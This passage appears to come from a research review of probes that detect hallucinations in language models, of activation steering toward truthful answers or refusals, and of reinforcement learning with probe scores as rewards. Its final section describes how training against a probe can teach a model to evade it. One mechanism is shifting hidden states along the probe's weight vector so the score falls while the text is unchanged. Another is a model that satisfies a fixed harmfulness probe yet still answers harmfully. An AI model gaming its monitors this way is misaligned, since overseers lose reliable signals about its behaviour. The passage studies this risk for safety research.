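A flag multiplies the odds that a detail is false by 0.65/0.10, or 6.5. Odds of 1 to 9 become 6.5 to 9, so a flagged detail is still more likely to be true than false. When errors are more common, a flagged detail is more likely to be false, but so is an unflagged one.

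Fact-checkers can use the flags to decide what to check. In the first case, looking up the 155 flagged details would find 65 of the 100 errors, compared with about 16 for 155 details chosen at random. This could save a lot of money, since Obeso and colleagues paid about $0.70 per reply to have Claude check everything by web search.

Another use is to delete whatever the probe flags. In the first case, this lowers the error rate from 10% to 4% and removes 10% of the true details, a much better tradeoff than on SimpleQA. The estimate that half of the correct answers must go therefore applies to hard questions with a single answer and can't be assumed to hold for long replies. However, a sentence that has lost its date or name may contain very little information.

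A related method, conformal factuality, splits a draft into claims, scores their uncertainty and removes the least reliable ones (Huang, 2026, *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*). A probe could supply the scores. The method uses labelled examples to set the threshold for removing a claim. It guarantees a chosen level of reliability on average over replies similar to those examples, but not for any single reply.

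### Adapters that change the model

Obeso and colleagues added adapters to improve detection. Unlike a linear probe, these adapters can alter what the model writes, because they change the hidden states from which it generates its next token.

To limit the damage, the researchers added a penalty during training:

L = (1 − λ) L_probe + λ KL(π_new ‖ π_original)

Here L_probe is the detection loss and π is the model's next-token distribution, computed with and without the adapters. The KL divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical. Raising λ from near 0 to near 1 shifts the training objective from almost only improving detection to almost only keeping the next-token distribution unchanged.

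These results are for Llama 3.1 8B. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4.1 preferred the changed model's reply to the original's, so 50% means no difference. MMLU measures accuracy on exam questions.

| Detector | KL divergence | Win rate | MMLU | AUROC on LongFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, no adapters | 0 | 50.0% | 70.9% | 0.854 |
| Adapters, no penalty | 0.105 | 35.9% | 63.4% | 0.894 |
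| Adapters, KL penalty with λ = 0.01 | 0.051 | 32.5% | 67.6% | 0.894 |
| Adapters, KL penalty with λ = 0.5 | 0.005 | 52.8% | 71.2% | 0.890 |

The stronger KL penalty lowers AUROC by only 0.004 and restores the quality of the replies. The adapters can apparently rearrange the hidden states in ways that help the probe while leaving the next-token probabilities almost unchanged. But most of the adapter results that Obeso and colleagues report, including the 0.90 for Llama 3.3 70B, come from a different, weaker penalty, under which the 8B model's win rate was only 34.4%. To get both good detection and good replies, one can use the strong KL penalty or run the adapted model as a separate reader, which requires a second pass.

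Some adapters also made the models more cautious. Llama 3.3 70B named the wrong referee for a match but added that it couldn't confirm the name. Llama 3.1 8B cited studies on collagen for arthritis, then wrote in its reference list that it couldn't find them. In another example, the model with the adapter gave safer but less detailed medical advice. Obeso and colleagues call these observations anecdotal. They saw the effect only when the probe read the last layer and the penalty was weak.

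### Steering towards true answers

Researchers have also tried to change outputs deliberately by adding a truthfulness direction to the model's internal activations, as Duan and colleagues did at the last layer in 2024. The best-known version is older. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, worked with LLaMA 7B and models derived from it. (They are a different group from the Li and colleagues who built HaluEval.)

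They intervened on attention heads, the separate units that carry out the attention step within a layer. First they trained a linear probe on each head's output at the last token of right and wrong TruthfulQA answers. The best head classified 83% of held-out answers correctly, while many others did no better than chance. They selected the most accurate heads, 48 in their preferred setting, and changed each one's output at every token the model generated:

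new output = old output + α σ θ

θ points from the average for false answers to the average for true ones, σ is the spread of the head's outputs along θ, and α sets the strength. The added vector is the same for every question.

Steering raised the share of answers that were both true and informative from 32.5% to 65.1% for Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions. Informativeness matters because a model could get a perfect score for truth by answering "I have no comment" every time, and stronger steering produced more such replies. For Vicuna, another LLaMA derivative, the truth score rose from 55.6% to 88.6%, but the combined score rose only from 51.5% to 74.0%. Since the combined score is the product of the truth and informativeness scores, informativeness must have fallen from about 93% to 84%.

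Prompting raised LLaMA 7B's combined score more than steering did when both methods could use 5% of the TruthfulQA questions. Putting example questions and answers in the prompt raised the score from 30.5% to 49.5%, while steering raised it to 43.5%. Using both raised it to 51.4%.

The same vectors, computed from TruthfulQA, helped less on trivia. With steering, LLaMA ranked the right answer above a false one written by GPT-4 on 91.1% of TriviaQA questions, compared with 89.6% without it. Because both answers were supplied, the test doesn't show whether steering would correct answers the model writes itself.

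In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested whether adding a difference-of-means direction would correct wrong answers. They used 500 TriviaQA questions and seven models of up to 7 billion parameters, and added the direction at one layer, at the last token before the answer, with six different strengths. No wrong answer became right in any of the 42 combinations of model and strength. This may be due more to the intervention than to the direction. A vector that changed many answers should have corrected a few by chance, so the complete lack of corrections suggests that it changed very few. Li and colleagues, by contrast, intervened at every token and in many attention heads.

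There is also a more basic reason to expect little from steering on factual questions. A vector that is the same for every question, like the one Duan and colleagues added, can only shift the model between answers it is already fairly likely to give, or make it more likely to give a denial or decline to answer. TruthfulQA suits this method unusually well because it rewards denials. When Ying and colleagues added specific and general directions on SimpleQA, the odds of the right answer barely changed.

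#### Steering a model to refuse

Making a model decline to answer is easier than making it correct itself. Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination reduction with CASAL*, asked a model each question ten times and counted the question as known if at least seven answers were right, and as unknown if at least seven were wrong. They averaged the hidden states at the end of the question for each group and used the difference between the averages as the "unknown" direction. They then trained part of a single layer to move the hidden states of unknown questions further in this direction and those of known questions the other way, which builds the steering into the weights.

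On one group of questions about less popular subjects, training reduced the share of unknown questions the model attempted from 74% to 23%. It also reduced accuracy on known questions from 91% to 84%. Because the direction comes from the question alone, the method may be especially weak on errors about familiar subjects, as it was when Cheang and colleagues trained a model to refuse. Yang and colleagues tested only short answers and left long replies to future work.

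### Steering longer text

In long text, a model can lower its error rate just by saying less. Suppose a biography makes 50 claims, 40 of them true. If steering makes the model drop ten doubtful claims, six of them false, the share of true claims rises from 80% to 90%, but the biography loses four true claims and gains none. Huang therefore recommends measuring the number of supported claims as well as their share.

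Several recent experiments on longer text show side effects of steering but do not measure this trade-off for factual errors. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (2025) steered properties of summaries with difference-of-means vectors and reports that strong steering consistently caused repetition and invented facts. When O'Neill and colleagues steered away from hallucination, their summaries also became repetitive.

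Newer methods adjust the strength of the intervention based on the current hidden state. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), such methods restored honest behaviour in Llama 3.3 70B and a Qwen model given malicious instructions, without making the text more repetitive as the conversation went on. This is encouraging for text quality, but a model that no longer lies when instructed to may still make factual errors.

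Steering can also reduce one kind of hallucination while increasing another. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) steered models to rely more on a supplied text. The models' answers improved when the text contained updated facts that contradicted what they had learned. When the text was a distractor, every steering method significantly reduced accuracy.

### Training with probe scores as a reward

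Prasad and colleagues used probes to train a model to correct its own long replies. When their detection probe flags a detail in a reply from Gemma 3 12B, they prompt the model in a separate context to either maintain the detail or write a retraction or correction. Two other probes, one for retractions and one for corrections, score the result. Both were trained to predict the grades that Gemini 2.5 Pro would give with web search.

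The reward is the probe's score multiplied by the original Gemma's ratings for legibility and relevance. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model's weights to make high-reward responses more likely. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800. The researchers estimate that grading every response with Gemini would have cost about $344,000.

The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%. It generated 32 candidate responses for each flagged detail and used the reward probes to choose among them. The 58 percentage points came from three sources:

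- 10 from the trained model making fewer errors in the first place
- 35 from inserting corrections while the model was still writing, which made the rest of the reply more accurate
- 13 from the corrections and retractions themselves

Most of the benefit therefore depends on continuing to run the probes after training. Even without training, the original Gemma achieved a reduction of roughly 31% with the same detection probes and inserted corrections.

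The improvement doesn't seem to come mainly from saying less. The original model produced 63.6 checkable details per reply, the trained model 63.4, and the trained model with inserted corrections 59.1. The original's replies contained 17 or 18 false details each, so even if all 4.5 missing details had been false, removing them would have cut false details by only about a quarter. Gemini compared 1,000 pairs of replies for completeness, clarity, specificity and accuracy, and chose the trained model's reply, without inserted corrections, 50.9% of the time.

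Still, a reader learns from a retraction only that something was wrong. The system corrected 22% of the errors that the probe caught, retracted 36% and mishandled the rest. In rare cases, repeated corrections made the remaining text degenerate. The final evaluation again relied on Gemini, so some of the measured gain could come from the system learning what Gemini accepts.

*Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) applies a similar idea to answers based on retrieved documents. The reward comes from a small fixed classifier that takes the size of the attention heads' outputs as input.

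#### Whether the probe stays accurate

Training a model to lower a probe's score could teach it to do so without making its text more accurate. Suppose the model subtracts c times the probe's weight vector w from its hidden states, and later layers add it back. The probe's score before the sigmoid falls by c‖w‖², but the text stays the same.

Prasad and colleagues computed rewards from the hidden states of the original Gemma as it read the trained model's text. This prevents the trained model from raising its reward just by changing its own hidden states, although training could still lead to wording that misleads the probe. After training, they also ran the reward probes on the trained model's hidden states. In a test with a single random seed, the chosen responses resolved errors about as often as before.

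The evidence for the detection probe is less direct. It had the 85% to 88% precision reported earlier on the trained model's replies, but the researchers give no figure for the original model at the same threshold. Training also never rewarded a lower score on this probe, so the model had little pressure to evade it.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested the riskier design, in which training pushes the model's hidden states across the probe's boundary. It targeted harmful and dishonest replies rather than hallucinations. When the harmfulness probe stayed fixed, the model learned to satisfy it but still gave harmful answers. When the researchers updated the probe after every training step, the model's behaviour changed too. On a test of whether Qwen3-14B contradicts its stated beliefs under pressure, its honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with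 a single linear probe and to 0.75 with a set of them.

New linear probes trained on the finished models still detected dishonesty with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 before training. But a probe only specifies what to avoid, and the models trained against harmfulness often produced disrupted text or changed the subject. One answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for chicken fajitas. A model trained this way against a hallucination probe might learn to write vague sentences that make no specific claims for the probe to flag.
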